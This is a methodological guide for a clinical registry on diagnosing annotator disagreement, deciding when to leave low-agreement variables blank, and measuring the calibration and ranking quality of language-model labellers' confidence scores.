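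Reading disputed cases can also leave the cause of the disagreement unclear if no annotator has coded them twice. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), students labeled evaluative language in TED talks. One student marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as containing no evaluation. Imamovic and colleagues suggest fatigue or inattention, but also note that the two students who coded the sentence had different native languages. If the student had coded it again and changed the label, inattention would have been the better explanation.

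### Evidence that is missing from the text

The registry can check whether the notes contain enough evidence by asking each registrar to copy out the words they based their label on. If neither registrar can quote anything relevant, both were guessing. If they quote different passages, one may have missed something, or the note may contradict itself. If they quote the same passage and still choose different labels, the problem is in the codebook or the concept.

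The quotations will also show where the registrars interpret missing information differently. If a note does not mention perineural invasion, one registrar may enter "absent" and the other "not documented". A table of which labels the registrars confuse will show this quickly, and one sentence in the codebook can resolve the disagreement.

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) used written justifications in a similar way in *Agreement Is Not Validity*. Two raters diagnosed why students had made mistakes in 100 excerpts from online mathematics lessons and gave a reason for each label. They disagreed on 29 excerpts (kappa = 0.588), and settling those cases against the transcript and codebook took about 90 minutes. In the final labels, 21 excerpts did not contain enough information for a diagnosis, including one in which the student's answer broke off before the result. Cohn and colleagues did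 not compare coding with and without justifications, so support for asking for quotations comes more from reasoning than from measured benefit.

### Revising the codebook

If coders read the same evidence differently, the registry should clarify the codebook and have them code again. Nakamura and colleagues tried this on one variable, whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. They wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

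Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the coders had written the new rules and were labelling the same texts again. But the models had no memory of the first round, and most of the recent ones also agreed more closely with the humans. Several reached alphas between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. A registry should test its revision on new notes, with at least one registrar who did not help write it.

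*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) also found that better instructions improved agreement. The same six coders' kappas with the codebook author's labels were 0.68 to 0.81 under an earlier set of rules and 0.84 to 0.91 under the finished codebook. These figures show that the codebook conveyed its author's judgement, which may differ from that of other experts.

High agreement within a team can hide a poor codebook, because members learn unwritten rules from each other. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) cites a codebook for politicians' statements about European summits. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders using the released codebook reached only about 0.43. Like those independent coders, a model has only the written codebook to work from.

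Tai and Li propose a way to find the faulty rules. A model labels cases that already have reference labels, and a reviewer reads five to ten documents for each common type of error. For each document, the reviewer decides which of four explanations fits:

- The codebook clearly supports the reference label, so the model made an error.
- The codebook clearly supports the model's label, or similar documents have different reference labels, so the reference labels need checking.
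- The codebook is incomplete or contradicts itself, and clearer wording would settle the case without changing the concept.
- Settling the case would require a new criterion, which is a decision for experts in the subject.

Tai and Li revise a rule only if the same fault appears in most of the documents they read for that error. In a codebook for political violence in Pakistan, the definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification applied the label whenever a body had bullet wounds. They fixed that rule and tightened the vague category "other". On 1,045 new reports, the model's F1 score for "other", which combines the share of true cases found with the share of assigned labels that are right, rose from 0.43 to 0.54. They kept the rule on government attacks on civilians unchanged because near-identical reports had received different reference labels.

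A codebook revision that helps one model may hurt another. When Tai and Li clarified a rule in the summit codebook to fix Gemma's errors, F1 on the affected category rose by 0.044 for Gemma but fell by 0.029 for Llama. The registry should test new wording on the model it will use, as well as on people.

### Contested concepts

A concept is contested if trained coders read the same evidence, follow a clear rule and still disagree after discussing the case. No test shows this directly, so the registry can call a concept contested only after ruling out the other causes of disagreement. It should be cautious about doing so after one round of revision.

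A rule can also produce agreement without resolving the underlying disagreement. For example, a rule to enter "absent" in every unclear case would raise agreement on perineural invasion but record some doubtful cases as definite negatives. Nakamura and colleagues warn that such rules can make labels less valid, and they propose analysing ambiguous texts under both possible labels instead. After revising a rule, the registry should therefore ask the clinicians who use the data whether it still measures what they need.

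### Using models to find ambiguous cases

Experts cannot double-code all 10,000 notes to find the contested ones, but several models can label them cheaply. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether models also have difficulty labeling the texts that people disagree on. They held out one human coder at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. A coin toss would match the held-out coder 50% of the time. On the seven tasks with alphas above 0.4, the 13 models matched the held-out coder on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they split. On the other seven tasks, the figures were about 81% and 65%.

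The models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. The study measured this with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes". It is 0 if all models agree and 0.5 if they divide evenly. Two dissenters among 13 models give 0.26. On the higher-agreement tasks, the average was 0.075 for texts on which the three humans were unanimous and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed. On the lower-agreement tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

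More expertise did not remove the disagreement. For two of the tasks, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists with doctorates, each of whom labelled 20 texts. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 60% where the models agreed least. Crowd workers also disagreed more on contested texts across all the tasks, but their disagreement is less informative because much of it probably reflects inattention. On the easy texts in the specialists' two tasks, they matched the specialists only 68% of the time, compared with about 90% for the models.

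*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement between models to choose which remarks experts should label. Two education experts had been developing a codebook with 29 labels for what tutors do in lessons. Six models applied its earliest version to 6,595 tutor remarks. Each expert then labelled 60 of the remarks on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers, and explained each choice. Another model used the labels and explanations to rewrite the codebook.

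On 4,032 other remarks, the models' combined labels matched the experts' 53.4% of the time with the original codebook and 64.9% with the rewritten one. A version that the experts had revised by hand over six months scored 57.8%. The new method took each expert about three hours, but both had already spent an estimated 300 hours on the project, so experts new to the material might not do as well. When a model rewrote the codebook from the disputed cases alone, without expert input, accuracy was 53.1%, no better than with the original. Asking the experts to check the model's proposed revisions gave 53.7% at best. The study covers one project and tests how well models apply the codebook, not whether new human coders would agree more.

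### Separating model error from ambiguity

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, estimate how much of a model's error comes from an ambiguous task. Two people who had no part in making the reference labels code 20 to 40 cases with the same instructions as the model. If h is their error rate against the reference labels and m is the model's, then

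$$\text{task-driven error} = \frac{h\,m}{h+m}, \qquad \text{model-specific error} = m-\frac{h\,m}{h+m}.$$

If the fresh coders are wrong on 20% of cases and the model on 30%, the formula attributes 12 percentage points of the model's error to the task and 18 to the model. Xu and colleagues worked with ordered scales and apply the formula separately to errors of one step and errors of two or more. They suggest adding examples of borderline cases when most errors are one step, and rewriting the definition when larger errors are more common. On a scale for how far a teacher builds on a student's remark, most human errors were one step, and optimising the prompt with 200 labelled examples substantially improved the model's accuracy.

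On four education tasks, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 reduced model-specific error but changed task-driven error by less than one percentage point. Xu and colleagues take this as support for the method, but some of the stability comes from the formula. If the model's error rate in the example fell from 30% to 20%, task-driven error would fall only from 12 to 10 points. The formula also doesn't account for which cases are wrong, so it gives the same result when people and the model make mistakes on completely different notes. A registry should check whether the errors fall on the same notes before attributing them to the task.

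### When models agree and are wrong

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Cohn and colleagues gave their 100 lesson excerpts to GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The models agreed with one another at kappas of 0.755 to 0.781, but with the final human labels at only 0.524 to 0.597. A majority vote of the three models reached a kappa of 0.568 with the human labels, no better than the best single model.

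The models shared a bias toward diagnosing a gap in the student's understanding, which was their most frequent error whatever the true cause of the mistake. They also seldom identified missing evidence, judging that 9% to 10% of excerpts had too little information for a diagnosis, compared with 21% for the human raters. All three diagnosed such a gap for the student whose answer had broken off. A registry that used disagreement between models to find ambiguous notes would overlook a similarly incomplete note.

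Shared errors are common in other settings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models as judges of other models' answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best model alone. Using more accurate models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors tend to be more similar.

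The specialists in Nakamura and colleagues' study mostly agreed with the models on the texts where the models agreed most with each other. But the study compared them on only ten such texts for each of two tasks, and neither task had a label for missing evidence. The registry should send its experts a random sample of the notes on which all the models agree, along with the notes on which the models differ.

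### A protocol for one variable

A reasonable start is 200 randomly drawn notes, each coded by two of three registrars working separately. Rotating the pairs shows whether one registrar disagrees with the other two unusually often. A raw agreement of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points with 200 notes and six with 100. Each registrar should also recode 20 of their own notes about a month later. At $12 a review, the 400 first labels and 60 repeats cost $5,520, and the cost per variable falls if registrars code several variables in one reading.

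For each variable, the registry should compute raw agreement, alpha with its margin of error, agreement on each label, agreement between each pair of registrars, and each registrar's agreement with themselves. It should not average across variables. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts who both coded 100 responses had an overall kappa of 0.58, but a kappa of 0.91 on whether a response contained an explicit apology.

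The registry should then test the causes in this order, starting with those that need the least new work:

1. **Rare label.** If raw agreement is high and alpha is low, add notes likely to contain the rare label and measure agreement on them.
2. **Coders.** Look for a registrar who disagrees with both of the others or is inconsistent on the repeats, including repeats of an easy variable. Retrain or replace that person and have someone else recode their notes before continuing.
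3. **Missing evidence.** Have the registrars quote the deciding words for every disputed note and for about 20 notes on which they agree, since two people can make the same guess.
4. **Codebook.** Group the remaining disputes by the pair of labels involved, read five to ten notes from each group and revise any rule that causes trouble in most of them. Have the registrars code 100 new notes with the revised codebook.
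5. **Contested concept.** Have the registrars discuss the disputes that remain. If they still disagree and cannot point to a rule that needs fixing, treat the concept as contested.

If the registry revised the codebook first, it might spend weeks rewriting sound rules because one registrar had not read them.

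## When to leave a low-agreement variable unlabelled

The registry's variable "reason treatment stopped" records whether a patient stopped treatment because of side effects. Suppose about half the notes get each label, and two experts still agree on only 70% of notes after the registry retrains its coders and revises the codebook. The registry then has to decide whether any label, from a model or a person, is worth entering.

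Researchers use such labels to estimate clinical outcomes. *Automated NLP Extraction of Clinical Rationale for Treatment Discontinuation in Breast Cancer* tested whether software could extract the reason for stopping treatment from the notes of 6,816 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The aim was to estimate how often treatment was toxic and how long patients lived without their cancer progressing. Changing a patient's label from "side effects" to "cancer progressed" would change both estimates.

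### What 70% agreement implies about accuracy

Assume that every note has a true answer, that each expert is wrong with the same probability e whichever answer is true, and that experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong. If A is their rate of agreement,

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

At A = 0.70, each expert is wrong on 18.4% of notes (e = 0.184), so a perfect model would score 81.6% against one expert's labels. The majority label of three experts is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, and the probability of this is 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or 8.9%.

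| Agreement between two experts | Error rate of each expert | Perfect model's score against one expert | Error rate of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3% | 94.7% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 3.5% |
| 70% | 18.4% | 81.6% | 8.9% |
| 60% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 18.7% |

With more than two labels, two wrong experts may choose different wrong labels. If they always did, 70% agreement would imply an error rate of 16.3%, so the ceiling would change very little.

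Low agreement also makes good and bad models harder to tell apart. At 70% agreement, a model that is right on 90% of notes scores about 75% against one expert, and a model that is right on 80% scores 69%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to six. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) makes the general point that closer agreement with human labels may not mean greater accuracy.

A score above the ceiling is a warning sign. *TamilEOT* (2026), a data set for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished, estimates that its labels are 99.3% correct where two sources agree and 93.5% correct where they differ, or 97.1% overall. A model that scored much higher than 97.1% would be reproducing the labellers' mistakes. The best model scored 86%, so label quality was not yet limiting performance. If a model scored 90% against one expert on "reason treatment stopped", the registry should suspect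 that it had learned that expert's habits, perhaps from examples in the prompt.

The ceiling is higher than the experts' agreement with each other, which some studies use instead. In *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* (Šuvalov, 2026), two medical experts classified why patients stopped taking statins in 100 cases, using seven categories. Their kappa was 0.64, which the study treats as an upper bound on model performance, but GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.59 with the first expert and 0.85 with the second. Both experts' errors lower their agreement with each other, while a model's agreement with one expert is lowered only by that expert's errors and the model's own.

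### Shared errors and missing truths

Experts who trained together may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement overstates their accuracy. Suppose all the experts misread the same 10% of notes, make independent errors on the rest, and agree on 70% overall. Each expert is then wrong on 29% of notes, and a majority vote of three is wrong on 20%, including the shared 10%, which adding experts would not correct.

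*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats a model's score against combined human labels as a lower bound on its true accuracy. Shared errors undermine this bound too, because a model that makes the same mistakes as the human annotators can score higher than its true accuracy.

Some notes may have no true answer. A patient with nausea and a growing tumour may have stopped treatment for both reasons, and the note may not show which mattered more. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, therefore define the correct answer as the one that most experts would choose. If a share p of experts would choose it, another expert from the same group has probability p of being scored correct. The 81.6% in the table can then reflect divided opinion without any expert having made a mistake.

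Chest X-rays fit this account closely. Five radiologists labelled each of 500 images for nine findings, and Elangovan and colleagues scored three other radiologists against the majority label. The three agreed with the majority 95% of the time when the five were unanimous and 63% when they split three to two. For one finding, the presence of support devices, the models trailed the radiologists by more than 22 points of F1 on the unanimous images but were slightly ahead on the split ones. A test made up of disputed images would have hidden the models' weakness. Elangovan and colleagues also argue that an adjudicator who settles a dispute between two doctors adds only one more opinion, since another adjudicator might have decided differently.

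The registry also needs to know how disagreement is spread across notes, because different patterns can produce the same 70% agreement. Experts could split 82 to 18 on every note, or they could be unanimous on 40% of notes and evenly split on the other 60%. In the first case, abstaining on selected notes achieves little because all are equally doubtful. In the second, a model could safely label 4,000 of the 10,000 notes, and the registry would only have to decide what to do with the other 6,000.

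Three labels per note cannot distinguish these patterns, because all three experts agree on 55% of notes in both. With five labels per note, three-to-two splits would occur on about 23% of notes in the first pattern and 38% in the second. Having five experts label 100 notes would cost $6,000 and would usually show which pattern is closer.

### The price of a review that is often wrong

For "reason treatment stopped", an expert review has an expected cost of 12 + 0.184 × 200, or about $49, compared with $18 for tumour type. Errors that remain after review account for three quarters of the $49. A review is cheaper than the model's label only when the label has less than a 76% chance of being right. If the model is as accurate as an expert, its label has an expected cost of $37, so a review only adds $12.

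Leaving a variable blank is the best choice when a blank costs less than both $49 and the expected cost of the model's label. At $30 per blank, for example, the registry should accept labels that are at least 85% likely to be right and leave the rest empty. This threshold applies to the probability that a label is right, not to its agreement with one expert. Under the independent-error assumptions, a label that is 85% likely to be right will match one expert's label about 72% of the time, and requiring an 85% match would reject even a perfect model.

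A panel can improve on a single review, but only slightly at these prices. Three reviews per note would cost $36 in fees plus $18 for the remaining errors, or $54 in total. If the registry calls a third expert only when the first two disagree, it gets the same majority label, but the average fee falls to $27.60 and the total to about $45. With the shared errors described earlier, the total rises to $68, and leaving the variable blank becomes worthwhile even when a blank costs much more.

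These calculations do not apply if a note has no true answer, because the $200 was the cost of a wrong label, and a panel cannot correct a label that is neither right nor wrong. The harm then comes from presenting a disputed matter as settled, which the registry can avoid by recording the dispute.

### Alternatives to a blank

The first step is to revise the codebook, because a revision can help with every note. But a revision can also raise agreement while making the labels less valid. For example, the rule "Enter yes if the word 'nausea' appears" would produce near-perfect agreement but would not reliably record why patients stopped.

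Merging categories helps when coders confuse labels that nobody needs to tell apart. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, two experts and a model classified what happened to a chatbot's claim after a user disputed it. Where the experts agreed, the model matched them on 44.9% of responses with four categories and 85.2% with two, "keep" or "drop". Part of that gain is automatic because a guess is more likely to be right with two options. Merging "side effects" with "cancer progressed" would also raise agreement but make the variable useless for a study of toxicity.

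The registry could instead code something more observable. Šuvalov used pharmacy records to identify patients who had gone a year without buying a drug, counted them as having stopped it, and used the notes only to find the reasons. The model found a reason linked to a diabetes drug in only 625 (2.6%) of 24,040 notes from patients who had stopped one. For statins, the figure was 0.9%. Notes also left out who had made the decision, so "Statins – stopped" could describe a doctor's order or a patient's choice. Such phrases caused a disproportionate share of the model's errors in coding who decided.

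A registry could record whether a note mentions a side effect in the month before the last dose. This would not show why the patient stopped, so analysts would have to argue for the causal link themselves. Šuvalov's study made that link during coding. Once pharmacy records showed that a patient had stopped, it counted a remark such as "caused diarrhea" as the reason, even if the note did not mention stopping. The study acknowledges that some of these symptoms may have been coincidental.

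Another option is an "ambiguous" code. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that without one, different views can produce the same labels. Suppose 60% of experts are sure that side effects were the reason in one note, and 40% are sure that they were not. On a second note, every expert thinks both answers are defensible, but 60% happen to pick "yes" when made to choose. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal the underlying views unless raters have an option such as "maybe" and always use it when both answers seem reasonable. The alternative is to let raters select every reasonable answer.

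In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a model as three ratings without it. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. Choosing a model by its agreement with forced labels gave results up to 31% worse than choosing it by agreement with sets of reasonable answers.

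The "ambiguous" code needs a narrow definition, such as "the note supports two answers and a careful reader could defend either". Šuvalov's "Indeterminate" category covered reasons that were "unclear or unspecified", which combines conflicting evidence and missing evidence under one label. The registry should record "ambiguous", "not stated" and a model's abstention separately.

It should also check that the model uses these codes, since models tend to fill gaps. *Evaluation of large language model (LLM)-based clinical abstraction of electronic health records*, a study involving the company Tempus, looked at fields in lung cancer records that two human abstractors had both left empty. The model entered a value in 38.5% of the biomarker fields and 4.9% of the others. Most of these values were not made up, and the model often included results from Tempus's own tests, while the abstractors recorded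 only those from other laboratories. In the finished data, however, fields that the abstractors had meant to leave empty would look complete.

When experts hold settled but different views, the registry can keep all their labels or store the share of experts who chose each one. Researchers call this perspectivism, and Imamovic and colleagues recommend exploring it for subjective tasks. A note with four "yes" labels and one "no" would have a "yes" share of 0.8. Adding up these shares over a random sample estimates how many labels of each kind experts would give, without deciding the label for any single patient. But small panels measure the share imprecisely. If 60% of experts would say "yes", the share in a panel of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

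| Why experts disagree | Response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The codebook is vague or contradicts itself | Revise it and code again | A mechanical rule may miss the concept |
| Coders confuse neighbouring categories | Merge the categories | Users may need the distinction |
| The variable asks for a motive or cause that notes rarely give | Code an observable event | Users must infer the cause |
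| The note is silent | Find another document or enter "not stated" | Models may fill the gap anyway |
| The note supports two answers | Add an "ambiguous" code | Coders may use it to avoid hard cases |
| Experts hold settled, different views | Keep every label or the distribution | Each note needs several experts |
| Experts make independent mistakes | Use a panel | Shared mistakes remain |
| No other response is worth its price | Leave the field blank | Partial information disappears |

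### Abstaining when the model and the crowd differ

Most selective prediction estimates whether a model is likely to be right. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how closely the model's spread of probabilities resembles the spread of human opinion.

The method uses a base model, trained on majority labels, to give a probability for each label, and a second, smaller model to estimate how a crowd of annotators would divide on the same text. The system measures the distance between the two distributions and abstains if the distance is above a threshold. But if the model and the crowd are both split evenly, the distance is zero and the system accepts the label. Khurana and colleagues therefore added a term that rises with the model's uncertainty, which improved most of the results on their main tests.

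The method was tested on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, using a data set with 100 human labels per item. At 90% accuracy, the best versions covered about 36% of cases, compared with 8% using the base model's confidence. At 80% accuracy, they covered 76%, compared with 62%. The test set had only 312 items.

In the hate speech data, too few texts had been labelled by enough of the same annotators to estimate directly how the crowd would label them. Khurana and colleagues instead trained a small model of each annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 texts, and combined the models' predictions. On the main test set, this method did about as well as ordinary confidence, covering 69.8% of texts at 90% accuracy against 69.3%. It did better than ordinary confidence on three unfamiliar data sets, but the best group of annotators to imitate differed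 between them. The published results use whichever group worked best, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

A cheaper approach, training the base model on how opinion divided among three to five annotators, reduced coverage at 95% accuracy from 48% to 32%. So few annotators represent the crowd poorly, and the trained model remained confident on many disputed texts.

A registry would struggle to copy the more successful experiment. At $12 a label, 100 expert opinions on one note cost $1,200, and few registries have 100 experts. The experiment also used RoBERTa-large as its base model, which is small and old by current standards. Disagreement between several current models is a cheaper but imperfect signal.

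### For and against leaving a blank

Forced labels hide how much experts disagree. If the registry published 10,000 forced labels for "reason treatment stopped", the table would not show that a second expert would have changed about 3,000 of them. The choice of labeller could also change the findings. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that small choices, such as the model or prompt wording, moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

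Leaving a variable blank discards information, because notes that split experts four to one and notes that split them three to two both end up as empty cells. Blanks may also be concentrated among certain patients or hospitals. Strict abstention can leave a variable almost entirely empty, as has happened with some crash attributes. Anyone using the data still has to drop the empty cases or fill them in, usually without having read the notes.

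These objections are weaker against an "ambiguous" code or a set of expert labels, because both record the dispute and keep the evidence. The case for abstaining is therefore strong when the alternative is a single forced label, and weaker when the registry can afford to store several. It usually can't afford to do that for 10,000 notes, so it may have to store several labels for a sample and leave disputed notes outside that sample blank.

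Camuffo and colleagues give the broadest recent advice on when not to use models for annotation. Their list includes contested concepts on which expert disagreement is meaningful, decisions about individuals with legal, ethical or material consequences, culturally sensitive material, content that needs expertise beyond the model's training, and tasks where the harm from errors outweighs the benefit of automation. In these settings they would avoid model labels or treat them as advice under strict human oversight.

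This advice is incomplete for contested concepts. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with attentive human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, and they see little reason to prefer the human label on quality alone. Replacing the model with one expert would cost the registry more and produce a label just as open to dispute. Human accountability is a better reason to keep people in charge of decisions about individuals, and it applies even when the model is accurate.

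### A decision rule

1. Find the cause of the disagreement, fix what can be fixed and measure agreement again on new notes. Continue only if it is still low.
2. Ask the people who use the variable whether every case needs an answer. If so, write a fixed rule that a coder can apply to the words in the record, use it for every case and flag the cases that it decided.
3. If not, ask whether a merged category or a more observable variable would serve the same purpose. If one would, switch to it and test agreement on about 100 new notes.
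4. Otherwise, have five experts label 100 notes. If the disputes fall within a recognisable group of notes, let the model label the others and apply the remaining steps only to that group.
5. Enter "not stated" where the note is silent. Where it supports two answers, or where experts hold settled but different views, enter "ambiguous" or keep the separate labels.
6. Where a true answer exists but experts often miss it, compare the expected costs of the model's label, a panel and a blank, and choose the cheapest.
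7. If most notes would end up blank, drop the variable.

For "reason treatment stopped", the process might well end at the third step. A safety researcher may be satisfied with a record of side effects near the last dose. If the researcher needs the reason itself, the registry should expect many "not stated" codes, because the Estonian notes rarely contained a reason.

### When forcing a label is right

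Cancer registries face a harder version of the problem when a report is vague about whether the patient has cancer at all. A radiologist may call a mass "worrisome", and two doctors could reasonably disagree about what that implies. The registry must still count the case or leave it out, because a count of new cancers has no category for uncertain cases. The second step of the rule therefore applies.

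Registries use a list of words to decide whether ambiguous wording establishes a diagnosis. Under the State of Oregon's list, terms such as "probable", "presumed" and "most likely" establish one, but terms such as "equivocal", "possible", "questionable", "suggests" and "worrisome" do not. Coders may not substitute synonyms, so "likely" does not count as "most likely". In cytology, the examination of loose cells, a qualifying term also needs support from a positive biopsy or a physician's clinical impression.

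The list will sometimes misclassify patients, because a mass described as "worrisome" can be cancer and one described as "probable" cancer may not be. But coders only have to check which word the radiologist used, rather than judge what the radiologist believed, so coders in different hospitals should reach the same answer. This makes counts comparable across places and years, which matters more for this purpose than the best guess about each patient.

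Cancer registries have also had a separate variable to mark cases that rest only on ambiguous wording, as CISMeF's *NAACCR ambiguous terminology as basis for diagnosis* describes. Registrars should not select these patients for research studies or contact them for annual follow-up. A later visit or an enquiry to the physician may confirm the cancer.

A forced label without a flag is harder to defend. Under KCR's *Reason No Therapy (Rad)*, a registry instruction for recording why a patient had no radiotherapy, coders enter 0 when radiotherapy was not part of the planned treatment, but also when the record does not mention radiation and there is no reason to suspect that the patient would have had it. An analyst who sees a 0 cannot tell which of the two applied. Code 8 handles uncertainty better. According to Omega Healthcare's *Tumor Tip of the Week* (2024), it means that a physician recommended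 radiation but it is unknown whether the patient received it. Under the same guidance, registrars should follow up these cases and replace the code when they find out.

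## Getting a usable measure of the model's uncertainty

The registry needs an uncertainty score for each label on the variables it still leaves to the model. The score can come from the model's own probabilities, from a confidence it states in words, from agreement between repeated runs or between models, or from a check on the evidence it quotes. These scores differ in cost and in how they fail. Some are good enough to set a threshold but not to compare the expected cost of accepting a label with the price of a review.

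### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model labels tumour type in 100 notes and gives a confidence score for each label. The registry groups the notes by confidence and counts how many labels in each group match the reference labels.

| Confidence | Notes | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 84% | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0.05 |

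Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the notes:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Here it is 0.50 × 0.11 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.095. Real scores take many values, so analysts first sort them into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width. The choice of bins affects the result.

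An uncertainty score ranks labels well if wrong labels get higher scores than correct ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. In the example, the AUROC is 0.65.

A score can be well calibrated but fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. The model is right on 74 of the 100 notes, so a confidence of 0.74 on every note would have an ECE of zero but would not help identify the errors. Subramani and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a score of 0.75 for every right answer and 0.25 for every wrong one separates them perfectly but has an ECE of 0.25.

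If the registry sets its threshold by counting errors in a labelled sample, it needs the model's confidence only to rank the labels well. Eight of the 50 most confident labels are wrong, whether the model gives their confidence as 0.95 or 0.70. Chow's rule needs calibrated confidence because it compares that number with the costs of an error and a review. If an error costs $200 and a review costs $18, including the cost of experts' mistakes, the rule accepts labels with confidence above 0.91. It would accept all 50 labels at 0.95, although 16% are wrong and errors cost an average of $32 per label. On 10,000 notes with the same pattern, the registry would lose $14 on each of the 5,000 notes it didn't review, or $70,000 in total.

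Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. In temperature scaling, the analyst converts each confidence p to log-odds, divides by a constant T and converts the result back:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With T = 3, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.73. The analyst chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled cases. Scaling keeps the notes in the same order, so it cannot improve their ranking.

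### Label probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the codebook gives each label a letter, the registry can read the probabilities of those letters at the point where the model answers, and divide each by their sum. Suppose A has a probability of 0.72, B 0.16 and C 0.02, with the other 0.10 spread over tokens that are not labels. The probability of A is then 0.72/0.90 = 0.80, and the uncertainty score is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. This takes one call to the model and costs nothing extra.

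The main obstacle is access to token probabilities. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran 19 language models on 18 social-science labelling tasks with 7,977 items in total, and none of the services they used returned usable token probabilities. A registry that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can always get them.

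Label probabilities are also less informative when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning has usually determined the label already, so the probability may be close to 1 even if a second run would have reached a different label. Small models can also favour a particular position in the list of options. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the first option on 49% of items, although it was correct on only 30%. Shuffling the options and averaging the probabilities reduces this bias but requires extra calls.

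With an open-weight model, the registry can also train a small classifier, or probe, to predict errors from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while answering. Subramani and colleagues compared such probes with the model's raw and rescaled probabilities, scoring each method from 0 to 1 on the quality of the resulting decisions to trust or decline an answer, across all thresholds. Averaged over six models, the scores on multiple-choice questions were 0.72 for the raw probability, 0.79 after rescaling and 0.83 for the best probe. On summaries of scientific papers, the best probes scored 0.78 against 0.77 for rescaling, so the registry should try rescaling first.

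### Confidence stated in words

The simplest signal to collect is a number from 0 to 100 that the model gives along with its label, which adds a few tokens to the output. Asking for this number hardly affected the labels in Ibrahim and Zaki's check on three tasks, where the median change in accuracy was 0.2 percentage points.

Earlier research found that models were systematically overconfident when they stated their confidence this way, but that is no longer true of all models. The table gives medians over 15 tasks for some of the 19 models. The other three tasks were pilots.

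| Model | ECE | Share of items with confidence of at least 0.9 | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.167 | 19% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

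Part of the top three models' lead depends on the choice of bins. Their confidence values cluster on a few round numbers, and with bins that each held the same number of items, ECE rose to 0.089 for Opus 5, 0.123 for Fable 5.1 and 0.156 for Sonnet 5. The medians also hide failures on individual tasks. On a task about empathy, all three models had an ECE above 0.5.

A poorly calibrated model may still rank its labels well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had more than three times the ECE of Opus 5, but a slightly larger area under its accuracy-coverage curve (0.801 versus 0.783). Because that area depends on label accuracy as well as ranking, the difference does not prove that Gemini's confidence ranks errors better. It still shows that ECE is a poor basis for rejecting a model when the registry plans to use a threshold.

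Temperature scaling then removed most of Gemini's disadvantage. Ibrahim and Zaki fitted the temperature on the three pilot tasks and applied it to the other 15. ECE fell from 0.233 to 0.076 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.312 to 0.060 for Llama 4 Scout, but rose from 0.066 to 0.086 for Opus 5, which had little miscalibration to correct.

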